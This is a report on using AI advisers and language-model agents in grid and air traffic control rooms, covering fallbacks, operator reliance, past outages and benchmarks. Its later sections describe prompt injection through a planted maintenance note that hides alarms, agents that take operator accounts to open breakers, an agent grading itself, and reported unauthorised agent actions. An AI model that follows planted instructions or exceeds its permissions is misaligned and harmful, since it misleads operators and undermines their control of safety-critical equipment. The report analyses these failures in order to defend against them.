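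*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes professionals finding a fault this way. Air traffic controllers watched Hawk and Falcon, the two Bluebird agents, on a display that marked which aircraft each agent considered relevant. Hawk had marked an aircraft because a faster one was behind it. The controllers saw that the faster aircraft was closing at only 12 knots, which they called "basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. They were commenting aloud on a simulation, though, and a controller handling live traffic would have less attention for the display.

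These results favour explanations that operators can check against what they know from other sources. For the switching adviser, a list of what it took into account would be more useful than a paragraph justifying its choice. If the list contains line loads, ratings and current weather but no forecast, an operator who knows about the storm can see that the adviser did not take the forecast into account.

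### Giving the operator something to check with

The operator can test the AI's advice with an independent calculation. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a grid assistant that produces a ranked list of switching actions in less than three seconds. The operator can test each action in a load-flow simulation before confirming it.

In the storm example, the bad proposal would pass a simple simulation, since opening B–C brings every line within its rating. The operator would also have to simulate losing A–C after B–C is opened, which would show town C without power. The software should run that second case automatically, because a hurried operator may not think of it.

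**Asking for the operator's judgement first.** *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) links poor reliance on AI to tools that deliver a finished recommendation and do not address the rest of the decision. The control room could instead hide the AI adviser's proposal until the operator has recorded a choice. The students in *NuHF Claw* did something similar, circling each intended action on a paper card before carrying it out and marking it again afterwards. If the operator writes "raise output near C" and the adviser then proposes opening B–C, the disagreement is a reason to look again. The record would also let the company measure how often operators abandon a correct choice.

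Recording a choice takes time and effort. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer help made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. Recording a choice might take one of the six minutes available for A–C, which seems acceptable, but it would take too long if the software allowed only 30 seconds.

**Stating uncertainty.** *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a grid dispatcher who receives each recommendation with its predicted effect and the AI's confidence. The dispatcher can accept it, ask for more information or look for another action. The confidence figure has to be calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 proposals marked "90%" are right. At 50 overloads a year, it would take at least two years to collect 100 such proposals, so most of the calibration has to happen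 in a simulator. Even a calibrated figure reflects only the AI's inputs. The AI might report 95% confidence in opening B–C because it has no information about the approaching storm.

### Testing the operator and the AI together

People change their behaviour when they use an AI, so testing the operator and the AI adviser separately cannot show how well they work together. The nuclear industry already tests control rooms as a whole. NUREG-0711, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses to review control-room design, calls for crews to work through realistic scenarios, including equipment failures, on a simulator with the actual displays and procedures. Assessors look at how both the plant and the crew perform.

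The Ohio State researchers want similar tests for AI, with separate results for cases where the AI does well, struggles and fails. They say that common frameworks, including the EU's legal requirement for human oversight, do not examine how AI changes people's decisions. They admit that their method is slow and expensive compared with automated tests of the AI alone.

Such a test has to include wrong advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) used simulated medical emergencies in which each of 35 clinicians received nine correct recommendations and three deliberately incorrect ones. A real switching adviser would be wrong far less than a quarter of the time, and people who have just seen several mistakes are likely to be more alert. The control room should therefore put a bad proposal after a long run of good ones, and should do so in a simulator, because Bainbridge warns that operators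 will stop trusting a live system if someone deliberately makes it fail more often.

Under the zero-failure rule, if 29 operators each face one bad proposal and all of them stop it, the test shows with 95% confidence that operators like these miss fewer than one in ten such proposals. The test needs 29 different people, because 29 catches by one person show only how that person performs. Many control rooms have fewer than 29 operators and would have to share the test with neighbouring companies.

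A miss rate of one in ten would let the company count the operator as a tenfold reduction in risk, the most that IEC 61511 allows for an ordinary control system. To show a hundredfold reduction, the company would have to test 299 operators without a single miss. Few companies could run that test, and the nurses' results suggest that few groups of operators would pass it. If the adviser needs a safeguard that reduces risk more than tenfold, the control room should use an independent technical limit.

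## Fallback when the AI fails or is withdrawn

An independent limit can stop a bad command from the switching adviser, but the overloaded line still needs relief. The same problem arises if the adviser crashes, its supplier withdraws it or the shift supervisor switches it off. The fallback is the arrangement that takes over in any of these cases.

### Kinds of fallback

Engineers have several terms for what a system does after a failure, and they use them loosely. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that writers on automated driving often used "fail-operational", "fail-degraded" and "fail-safe" without defining them, and that the definitions they did find were partly ambiguous. In a control room, the terms can have these meanings:

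| Fallback | After a failure | Water tank | Switching adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | The system stops in a harmless state | The inlet valve closes | The adviser can send no commands, and the breakers stay as they are |
| Fail-operational | Full service continues | A second controller holds the same level | A different program proposes remedies just as fast |
| Graceful degradation | Reduced service continues | A simple controller holds a lower level | A list of prepared remedies covers the commonest overloads |
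| Manual operation | People do the work | An operator works the valve | An operator finds a remedy with a power-flow program |

Closing the tank's valve ends the danger of an overflow, but blocking the adviser's commands prevents only the harm those commands could cause, while line A–C stays overloaded and keeps heating.

Whether stopping is safe depends on what the equipment does. A town can draw on stored water for hours after the pump that fills its tank stops, but a tunnel floods if its drainage pump stops, and stopping a power grid causes a blackout.

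When a British flight-planning system failed in August 2023, air traffic managers limited departures. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) points out that such limits cannot hold back aircraft that have already taken off. They also don't apply to flights from outside Europe and its neighbouring regions. Controllers have to guide all of these aircraft even if their computers have failed.

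### Fourteen minutes against fifteen

A fallback that depends on people works only if they finish before the harm happens:

detection + handover + decision + action < time until harm

Suppose the adviser crashes just as the overload on A–C begins. The operator takes one minute to notice, five to take over and check the state of the grid with the substation, five to choose a remedy and three to carry out the switching. This takes 14 minutes in total, and the line can carry the overload for 15.

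If every step takes a tenth longer, the total is 15.4 minutes and the fallback fails. The company therefore has to use the times that its slower crews achieve on a bad night. Larger changes break the condition outright:

| Change | Minutes needed | Minutes available |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 15 |
| The operator waits two more minutes for a frozen adviser to answer | 16 | 15 |
| The operator has not been following the grid and needs 15 minutes to take over | 24 | 15 |
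| The remedy is 75 MW from a power station that adds 5 MW a minute | 26 | 15 |
| Demand in town C jumps and pushes A–C above its 15-minute rating | 14 | 5 |

The decision is often the easiest step to shorten. If engineers have already tested and written down a remedy for each line, choosing one might take a minute, which would cut the total to 10 minutes.

### An alarm system that failed silently

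The blackout of 14 August 2003 left 50 million people in North America without power (Shepard, 2003, *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*). The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs the afternoon in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company.

Soon after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an alarm. New data built up behind it and overflowed its memory. The rest of the energy management system (EMS), the software that grid operators use to monitor and control the network, kept collecting correct readings. But FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn that the alarm system itself had failed, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy.

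At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm software failed, and its programs moved automatically to a standby server. The alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the standby failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, the operators' screens could take 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. Paper charts in the room kept scrolling but drew a flat line at the last reading, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

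Automatic messages alerted the computer staff to the server failures, but the staff didn't tell the operators. The computer staff finished restarting the main server at 15:08, but the alarms were still frozen. The staff believed they had fixed the server because its diagnostics showed every process running. An operator first reported the alarm problem to them at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. By then three high-voltage lines had tripped, and about 24 minutes later the failures began to cascade across the region.

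The operators had other information, including a 14:32 phone call from a neighbouring company about a line that had tripped and reconnected. The warning was correct, but FirstEnergy's operator dismissed it because the broken alarm system had given no alarm for the line.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, not to the alarm failure. The line failures support this view, because all three lines tripped on contact with overgrown trees while carrying only 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings. (The 15 minutes on A–C likewise assume trimmed trees.) Investigators also concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. However, operators who think the grid is healthy have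 no reason to disconnect customers.

### A backup that stopped on the same flight plan

When Britain's air traffic control system failed on 28 August 2023, the main system's shutdown was obvious, but the backup was useless. NATS, which runs the service, has a computer that extracts the British part of each flight plan and passes it to controllers. That morning the computer received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

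The software searched for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace. It discarded two candidates because they were missing from the airline's original plan, and accepted DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft therefore appeared to leave British airspace long before entering it. The software classed the plan as corrupt and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to keep false data from controllers.

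The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but ran the same software on the same type of hardware. This was a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables both a system and its backup.

The software had processed more than 15 million plans without meeting this combination of circumstances. Under the zero-failure rule, that record supports a claim of less than one failure in 5 million plans. A designer who assumed independent failures would expect both computers to fail on the same plan once in 25 trillion. But identical programs given identical input fail together, so the figure remains one in 5 million.

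As a fallback, staff entered plans manually at up to about 60 an hour, compared with around 800 for the computer in a busy period. Controllers also had four hours of stored flight data, but it became less accurate as aircraft changed speed or route. NATS estimated that staff could keep up with the changes for only about two hours. Managers limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, then to 60 from 12:20 and 30 from 13:00.

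The UK Civil Aviation Authority's panel found no safety incident resulting directly from the failure. But the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. Judged as graceful degradation, the fallback protected people in the air but gave everyone else very poor service.

### Make failure visible and the backup different

A monitor should check the result the operator needs, because FirstEnergy's diagnostics showed processes running normally while the alarms had failed. A separate device could send the switching adviser an invented overload, marked as a test, and sound a horn if the right answer did not reach the operator's screen. With a test every five minutes and one minute allowed for the answer, a failure could go unnoticed for six minutes, which would extend the 14 minutes to 19. To keep detection within one minute,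 the device could test every 30 seconds and allow 30 seconds for the answer.

The screen should also show the time of the last successful test, because otherwise a crashed adviser looks the same as one that has found no overloads.

How a backup should differ from the main system depends on the failure it is meant to cover. An identical spare works well for a broken disk, and NATS and its supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that their backup was mainly for hardware faults. An identical spare doesn't help when the data is wrong. NERC's *Failure of Energy Management System While Performing Database Update* (2013) describes a company whose staff restarted a standby server while trying to undo changes to a database. This created faulty files, which the system copied across all its parts.

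The connection between two copies can also fail. *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025), from PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, describes a network fault that left two communications servers both acting as the main one. Their databases no longer matched, and the company involved had to restart its energy management system (EMS) from scratch. These problems are still current. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced another lesson in June about a SCADA failover, the switch to a backup.

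Writing a second, different program is expensive. NATS does it for radio and radar but told the panel that the cost of developing, integrating and assuring one was the main obstacle. A cheaper safeguard is to quarantine any input that has just stopped the main system, so the backup never receives it. Frequentis Comsoft agreed that, with hindsight, it should have ruled out sending the same flight plan to the backup. It never set plans aside because later messages update earlier ones, so losing one can corrupt the next. Quarantine would be easier for the switching adviser, because each overload is largely a separate problem and an operator can deal with any that the adviser sets aside.

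A second copy of the adviser's model would therefore be a weak fallback. A printed list of remedies that engineers worked out with a power-flow program uses a different method and needs no server. The list can still fail for some of the same reasons as the adviser, such as a wrong rating for A–C in the company's records.

### How a fallback decays

A fallback that works when the AI starts may not work five years later, because the AI changes how the company runs the grid. In the triangle, after the second A–C line trips, the remaining one carries a third of town B's demand and two-thirds of town C's. Operators who need 14 minutes to respond must keep that flow within the line's 15-minute rating of 420 MW. When town C draws 350 MW, town B can draw up to 560 MW. If town B draws more, the company has to pay the power station near C to run.

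Suppose the adviser is now trusted to open B–C by itself and does so within a minute. The company can then rely on A–C's five-minute limit, say 460 MW. It saves money by letting town B draw 650 MW with the power station off, because a fault would put 450 MW on A–C and opening B–C would reduce this to 350 MW. Even if the adviser never makes a mistake, a fault that occurs while it is down leaves the operators five minutes for work that takes them 14. If A–C trips, A–B has to carry 1,000 MW, which exceeds its 15-minute rating.

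The company may also cut staff. Two operators on a night shift can share the work, with one phoning the substation while the other runs simulations. If the company keeps only one because the adviser handles most overloads, the 14 minutes may grow.

The operator who remains also gets less practice, the problem Bainbridge described. CISA similarly warns that manual skills fade, but its guidance gives no measurements of how fast. Staff may also never have been trained to work manually. NATS's second control centre had terminals for manual entry in 2023, but its staff had never learned to enter a full flight plan on them.

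**Reserved margin.** The company can give up some of the saving to keep a margin in reserve. Running the power station near C at 45 MW would reduce the flow after a fault from 450 MW to 420 MW and restore the 15 minutes. Running the station only when the adviser is unavailable would be cheaper, but operators would have to learn of the adviser's failure before a line trips and have time to start the station. That plan fails if one storm brings down both the line and the adviser's data feed, so the company has to find out what could disable both before choosing the cheaper option.

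**Minimum staffing.** The minimum number of staff should depend on the work the fallback requires, not on how busy a normal night is. But an owner can reasonably keep only so much manual capacity. NATS calculated that matching 80% of its computer's capacity by hand would take about 200 more people for the busiest seven months of the year, cost £10.75 million annually, and introduce more errors. The panel accepted that this was not justified on safety or cost grounds, but asked NATS to find ways to keep more capacity during a failure.

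If the AI fails or is withdrawn in air traffic control or on a power grid, it seems enough for operators to bring the system to a condition they can hold, even if this means fewer flights or planned power cuts. They don't have to match the AI's performance. The owner should work out beforehand how much service customers would lose, because otherwise the service that operators can maintain without the AI can shrink without anyone noticing.

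Staff should regularly practise running the control room with the AI switched off. The panel recommended regular rehearsals of major failures across British aviation, and noted that other sectors already hold them. An earlier inquiry, into a NATS failure in December 2014, had criticised the lack of joint planning.

A grid company could hold some drills in a simulator without warning, to measure how long operators take to notice the failure, and others on the live grid in mild weather, with the reserved margin in place. If the five operators handled 10 of the 50 yearly overloads without the adviser, each would get two a year.

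The drill times should then set the operating limits, so that a failed drill leads to more than a report. If crews take 17 minutes instead of 14, the company has to keep more spare capacity on the lines until the crews get faster.

### Losing the cloud or the supplier

CISA notes that some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. It tells owners to ask whether a supplier's product can run on site or without continuous access to the supplier's cloud. Owners should also specify when AI features can be switched off and that the operator controls the switch.

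An on-site fallback is useless if nobody can log in to it. One company described in NERC's *Loss of EMS* (2013) installed a second log-in server at its main control centre after a network change caused it to lose its EMS. During its 2023 failure, NATS had trouble verifying an engineer's password.

Thapa and colleagues also include cloud providers and update channels among the shared dependencies that can spread one fault to many companies. If two neighbouring control rooms use the same cloud service, an outage of that service would disable both their AI advisers at the same time. Neither should rely on the other's help, and regional plans should assume that every user of the product loses it at once.

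A supplier may also end a product or replace its model. A new model has to go through all the tests again, including the six years of live overloads, and no supplier will give that much notice. The contract should therefore let the owner keep running the tested model on its own computers after support ends. Without that right, the owner may have to work without AI for years, so the old method has to be good enough for long-term use.

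Repairs can depend on the supplier as well. Each time NATS reconnected its flight-plan system in 2023, the faulty plan was still at the front of the queue and stopped the system again. One engineer took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS waited more than four hours to call the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, which estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes and didn't think NATS's engineers could reasonably have found it alone. Calling earlier would have shortened the disruption, but even 30 minutes is too long for the overload on A–C.

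### Switching the AI off and on again

CISA wants owners to include ways of bypassing or replacing the AI in their existing safety and incident procedures. It leaves the thresholds to them. For the switching adviser, the rules might look like this, with invented figures:

| Go to the fallback when | Switch the adviser back on when |
|---|---|
| Two test overloads in a row get no correct answer | Engineers know the cause, and 60 tests in a row reach the operator's screen |
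| A monitor shows that conditions have left the operating domain | Conditions have stayed inside it for an hour |
| A proposal would have overloaded another line | A corrected version has passed the tests again |
| A cloud-based adviser loses its connection for one minute | The connection has held for a day |

Where a simple controller exists, the system can switch to it automatically. Switching back to the AI needs more care, because in both 2003 and 2023 some repairs only appeared to work.

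The operators should confirm that the function is back. FirstEnergy's computer staff never asked theirs and relied on diagnostics instead. Someone should also check every setting that was changed during the repair. On the day of the 2003 blackout, an analyst at the Midwest ISO, which oversaw FirstEnergy's part of the grid, was repairing a program that estimates the state of the network. He turned off the setting that ran it automatically every five minutes, fixed the fault, forgot to turn the setting back on and went to lunch. Together with a second data fault, this left the Midwest ISO without effective early warnings from 12:15 to 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

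After a restart, SCADA and the alarms should return before the switching adviser, in line with NERC's advice to bring back the essential computers first. NERC describes a control system in which a disk fault stalled one program for 57 seconds and caused a complete restart. Operators could neither monitor nor control the grid until every critical server and workstation had recovered.

Sometimes it is better to delay a restart. At 15:42 FirstEnergy's staff discussed a full restart, which would probably have fixed the alarms. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and the restart would have left them with even fewer tools for an unknown time. A company that has timed a restart in advance, and has another way to watch the grid during one, can make this choice with better information.

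NATS eased its flight limits gradually between 15:24 and 18:03. The adviser should also return in stages, first in shadow mode and then giving advice, before it is allowed to operate breakers again. It also needs a fresh reading of every breaker position. If the operators opened B–C by hand while the adviser was down, it could use old data and propose opening a line that is already open, or fail to account for town C's dependence on a single line.

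## Language models and agents in operations

The switching adviser has so far taken a fixed set of readings and returned one of a fixed set of actions. A control room could instead build it around a language model. The operator would type a question in ordinary words, and the model could read shift logs and procedures as well as line flows before answering.

Free-text input makes a language model harder to test. An operating domain can set a minimum and maximum load for town C, but it can't set similar limits on the sentences an operator might type. If the operator types "What should I do about the line to C?", the question could refer to A–C or B–C, and the model can give a fluent answer even if it picks the wrong line.

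A language model can give different answers to the same input. Suppose it handles a particular overload safely in 97% of runs. A single test will probably succeed, but if the same overload occurs ten times, the chance that the model handles all ten safely is 0.97^10, or about 74%. Testers therefore have to repeat each case. Engineers can usually reduce the randomness, but a small change in the operator's wording may still produce a different answer.

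Language models also produce made-up facts. According to AZoM, they learn to predict which words are likely to come next, without knowing what the words mean. The adviser might give a 30-minute rating for A–C, which has no such rating, in the same tone as the real 15-minute one.

An agent can call other programs, so it can act on false information that its language model generates. It might query the alarm database, set up a power-flow calculation, read the result and prepare a command. If a job has eight steps, and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time with no later step correcting an earlier mistake, it completes the job correctly about 85% of the time.

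Control rooms have good reason to be interested in language models because operators work with so much text. NERC's standards alone ran to 1,926 pages when *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposed a language-model assistant for grid operators. Regional and company manuals add thousands more, and an operator may need one paragraph from all this material during an emergency.

### Laboratory projects and live control rooms

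Choi and colleagues described eGridGPT as the first research effort to apply language models to decisions in a grid control room. They planned to train open models, such as Llama 3 and Mistral, on general power engineering, then on the industry's rules, and finally on one company's own records. The company would run the trained model on its own computers and test it with the exam that NERC sets for human operators. A person would make the final decision, partly because eGridGPT cannot be held legally accountable.

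The 2024 report's only result came from preparatory work, not live operation. Grid companies often use different names for the same equipment in their operating and planning models, and matching the names by hand takes weeks. Mistral 7B, a small model that newer ones have long surpassed, matched them in minutes. The team then simulated one event with the converted grid model and got nearly the same power flow and frequency as with the operating model. This is limited evidence, because a mismatched line that carried little power during that event would hardly have affected the result.

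The laboratory's alarm tool, the SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool (SEA-IT), is more recent. It runs a model on site, according to *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026). The June presentation shows a dashboard but no performance figures. It also lists obstacles to adoption, including confidentiality agreements that keep grid data out of training sets and extreme cases the AI has not encountered.

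Pacific Northwest National Laboratory published a report on language models for grid operators in May 2025. The lab is now working with Amazon Web Services on what AZoM calls neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learned pattern recognition with explicit knowledge, such as the physics of electricity. The partners hope it will help operators make decisions such as where to cut power during a wildfire. The tests run partly on Amazon's cloud. Under the security rules Kroposki described, a grid company would therefore have to move such a tool onto its own premises before using it.

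In July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced 278 AI research projects, several of them for grid operations. According to the trade magazine POWER, the Electric Power Research Institute won funding for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" aimed at local distribution networks. Siemens Energy leads a project much more like the switching adviser. With a national laboratory, a university and the utility in Orlando, Florida, it will build a prototype that generates switching options and ranks them by risk, technical limits and operators' preferences. The project's title includes the phrase "Autonomous Topology Control", but operators are to review every recommendation. As described, the prototype does not need a language model, because an optimiser could do the same job.

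Nearly all the July awards are for a first phase, which tests whether an idea merits more funding. None of these projects has reported that operators rely on a language model to run a live grid. Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, calls the wider field "almost entirely experimental rather than deployed".

### Tests on grid problems

A language model's answer can be fluent but physically wrong. In Trashchenkov's examples, a well-argued relay setting may disconnect the wrong equipment, and a clearly written restoration plan may cut off the wrong feeder. A person skimming the explanation, or a second language model grading it, might miss the error. The benchmark therefore excludes the explanation and uses a program to recalculate the physics of each solution.

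The benchmark contains 41 kinds of task, including corrective switching after a fault, which is the adviser's job. Trashchenkov tested three agents on it. The strongest configurations scored near the maximum, while a configuration with a smaller open model did worse. In a separate comparison, the cheaper and locally run models that companies tend to try first still made substantial errors. A control room that can't use the cloud may be limited to those models.

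The high scores apply to compact problems. About half the marking programs use an exact textbook formula and the rest use simplified models, so none runs a full grid simulator. Trashchenkov also found an error in one of the marking programs by treating failure by every agent as a sign that a task might be faulty.

Repeated attempts can inflate a score too. An agent that succeeds in 60% of attempts would score 99% if it had five attempts at each task and only the best one counted. It would score 8% if all five had to succeed. Trashchenkov allows another attempt only after a technical fault such as a dropped connection. Buyers should ask how many attempts the agent was allowed for any score a supplier quotes.

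*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can find the most severe pairs of failures in a simulated power grid. The grid has 46 lines and transformers that might fail, which gives 1,035 possible pairs. The agent may simulate only 80 pairs and must submit the 20 it considers most severe. Choosing 80 pairs at random would typically find one or two of the worst 20, so the agent has to use screening tools that need less computation to choose which pairs to simulate.

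The benchmark's most useful measure for a control room is the false-safe rate. The 52 most severe pairs count as dangerous, and the rate is the share of them that the agent fails to report with a simulation to support the claim:

false-safe rate = dangerous pairs not reported with evidence / all dangerous pairs

Even a perfect agent would miss 62% on this test, because it may report only 20 of the 52. The miss rate can therefore rank agents on this test, but it doesn't estimate how often an agent would miss a danger in a control room.

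The test compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with three locally run models: Qwen3.5, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Command-R-35B. Mistral-Nemo and Command-R date from 2024, and OpenAI has since released models stronger than GPT-5.5. The agents differed in how many severe pairs they found, how much of the simulation budget they used, whether they repeated simulations, and whether they formally submitted an answer. An agent can find the worst failure but omit it from its report.

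*PowerBench* (2026), which tests agents on generated industrial data, found a similar gap between finding evidence and using it. Several leading models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled when the answer depended on several. Many failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed, so better document search would not fix them. A question about the overload on A–C involves several devices, because the answer depends on the flows and ratings of all three lines.

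### Propose, check, decide

Designers commonly answer these weaknesses by letting the model propose an action, having a physics-based program check it, and leaving the decision to the operator. Choi and colleagues set this out in 11 steps for eGridGPT. Applied to the overload on A–C, the main ones are:

1. The operator asks how to relieve A–C. The system adds the latest SCADA readings.
2. The model reads the question and the data, and drafts proposals that the operator can't yet see. Suppose its first is to open A–B.
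3. A digital twin simulates the proposal. All 900 MW moves onto A–C, which can carry 420 MW for 15 minutes, so the software rejects it.
4. The model proposes opening B–C instead. The simulation shows 600 MW on A–B and 300 MW on A–C, both within their normal ratings.
5. The operator can add a complication, such as a failed communications link, and the twin runs the case again.
6. The software removes any option that would cause serious disruption and displays the rest.
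7. The operator chooses one, or none.

The solver, the program that calculates the flows, detected the dangerous first proposal without using any information about how the model works. It can detect such proposals only when someone has given it the right problem to solve. The table shows what happens to several errors the model might make.

| The model's error | Solver's result | What would catch it |
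|---|---|---|
| Proposes opening A–B | 900 MW on A–C, rejected | The solver |
| Invents a breaker | No such breaker, rejected | The solver's input check |
| Assumes the second A–C line is back in service | 240 MW on each A–C line, no overload | Comparing calculated flows with measured ones |
| Uses A–C's 15-minute rating for an overload that will last all evening | 400 MW against a limit of 420, accepted | Taking the limit from the company's records, with a timer |
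| Proposes cutting off 75 MW of customers in town C | 350 MW on A–C, accepted | A rule that tries switching and generation first, or the operator |
| Overlooks a voltage that would fall too low | Accepted, if the solver calculates only power flows | A more complete solver |

In the third, fourth and fifth rows, the solver correctly solves the wrong problem. The last row describes a real limitation. Mylonas and colleagues used a fast, simplified "DC" calculation that shows how power divides between lines but leaves out voltage limits. They warn that it does not replace a full security analysis. The triangle figures use the same kind of simplification.

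When a solver solves the wrong problem, it is usually because the language model wrote its inputs. Fixed code can instead copy the breaker positions, loads and ratings from the control room's own systems, so that the model chooses only which action to test. The code should also stop if the solver's starting flows differ from the measured ones, because a mismatch, such as 240 MW calculated on a line that is carrying 400 MW, means the solver has the wrong grid.

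Asking the model to try again after the solver rejects a proposal increases the number of bad proposals that reach the operator. Suppose 60 of every 100 proposals are good, 30 are bad in a way the solver detects, and 10 are bad in a way it doesn't. If the software discards the rejected proposals, the operator sees a bad proposal in 10 of every 100 overloads. If it asks again until a proposal passes, that rises to about 14 in 100. The designer should limit the number of attempts and show the operator how many failed.

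The operator should also be able to see the rejected proposals. If the company's records understate A–C's rating, the software may reject the best remedy before anyone sees it.

A tool that checks a model's advice must not depend on that model. eGridGPT's name-matching tool could break this rule if engineers used its output to build the digital twin, because a wrongly matched line would distort the simulation that tests the model's advice. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) suggests using generative AI to improve the estimate of the grid's state where measurements are missing. That could help operators, but if the AI invented a power flow, a bad proposal could pass the check.

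*Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent that applies this design to requests to connect new equipment to the grid. The agent approves or refuses each request based on simulated violations of operating limits. It also stores lessons from its failures and adds them to its later instructions. This changes the agent's behaviour without changing the model file, so a contract that counts only a new model file as a change would not cover it. The tested version of an agent has to include its instructions, stored memory and tools.

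### Testing the agencies' warning

CISA and its eight partner agencies warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and because invented answers would give operators false information. By safety they mean physical safety, such as preventing a chemical release or a dam failure.

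Supporters of the propose-check-decide design can reply that its model decides nothing. Suppose 5% of the model's proposals would overload a line and the solver misses 1 in 1,000 of those. Only 1 proposal in 20,000 would then be an undetected overload, which is a respectable rate for a system with an unreliable model.

However, suppose the model also sets up the wrong problem once in 100 overloads, and the solver accepts all of those proposals. If the operator catches nine out of ten, a bad action goes through once in 1,000 overloads, 20 times as often as the solver's misses. A better solver would hardly reduce the total number of bad actions. The operator may also catch fewer than nine in ten, because automation bias is likely to be strongest when the screen shows the answer as confirmed by physics.

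The warning is therefore right about a model that replaces a pump trip, because there is no time to check its output, and about one that decides which alarms operators see, because a power-flow solver can't detect an alarm that the model has left out. Reading the warning as a ban on proposals would go too far when an independent program checks every relevant limit and an operator has time to consider the result. The agencies' wording doesn't require that reading, and elsewhere they list recommendations to operators among the uses of AI and ask owners to limit active control without a person in the loop.

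CISA also asks owners to consider whether an established tool would be enough. For switching, it often would be. If a solver can test every proposal, an optimiser or a fixed list of actions can supply them, as the simple expert system did in the 2020 grid contest. A language model is more useful for finding the right procedure or explaining a cluster of alarms, provided it shows the original text and the operator can still see every alarm.

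### Hidden instructions and excess permissions

A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text and cannot reliably distinguish them. Prompt injection exploits this by placing an instruction in data the model will read. For example, a contractor's maintenance note might contain a sentence telling any AI that reads it to treat alarms from town C as tests. A human reader would find this odd, but an alarm assistant might follow the instruction and omit those alarms from its summary.

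The solver offers little protection here, because a missing alarm does not violate any physical law. One-way data transfer can prevent the assistant from sending commands to the plant, but the false summary still reaches the operator. The control room can limit the damage by giving the assistant only documents from known sources and keeping the ordinary alarm list beside its summary. Filters that look for suspicious text will miss some of it.

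The harm an injected instruction can do depends on the agent's permissions. An alarm assistant needs to read the alarm database and the procedures. If an engineer saves time by giving it an existing maintenance account, it may also be able to change alarm limits or operate breakers. The barrier has to be built into the system, because a written instruction not to do these things is not a control. Trashchenkov makes the same point about benchmarks, where an agent that can open the marking program might use it to grade itself.

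A control room should therefore judge an agent's authority by what its accounts and tools allow it to do, regardless of its instructions. An agent that only proposes switching does not need an account that can carry it out. If the control room later lets the agent open B–C, the SCADA server should accept only that command from it. An agent that reads outside text should not also be able to operate equipment, because a sentence in a document could then cause it to operate a breaker.

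### When an agent exceeds its instructions

An agent can also exceed its task when no attacker is involved. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 cases in which agents from four leading developers acted without authorisation during training or evaluation. The cases were disclosed between July and October 2026, and the co-founder says about half reached an outside party.

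NIST, NSA and CISA responded in October with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the term US agencies must now use for AI.

The ten voluntary practices deal with what the agencies call an SI control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. The examples go beyond computer break-ins to include agents "manipulating physical actuators in unauthorized ways". Breakers and valves are actuators, so the definition covers control rooms, though the agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents.

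An action counts as instructed if an attacker caused it, which leads to some odd distinctions. The definitions would probably apply to the switching adviser like this:

| What happens | Probable classification |
|---|---|
| With permission only to advise, it finds a maintenance account and opens B–C | Control incident |
| It tries to do this, and the server refuses the command | Near-miss |
| It opens B–C because of a hidden instruction in a work order | Cybersecurity incident |
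| It has permission to open B–C, and does so as a storm approaches | Ordinary error |

The Mitiga co-founder objects to leaving prompt injection out of the definition. Distinguishing a misbehaving agent from an attacked one helps investigators, because the two need different repairs. But the operator sees only that B–C has opened and can't wait to learn why, so the first response should be the same in every case: block the agent's commands, cancel its accounts and switch to the fallback.

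NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to give agents only the access their task requires, to expect them to find and exploit mistakes in the system's settings, to run drills, and to build ways of stopping agents quickly. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Isolating one computer may not be enough, since an agent may still have access to other services through its accounts.

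According to National Law Review's summary of practices for the later stages, organisations should keep monitors and logs where the agent cannot alter them, shut down the affected agent automatically and pause similar ones. In a control room, pausing similar agents could disable the alarm assistant along with the switching adviser if both use the same model, so the fallback has to cover losing them together.

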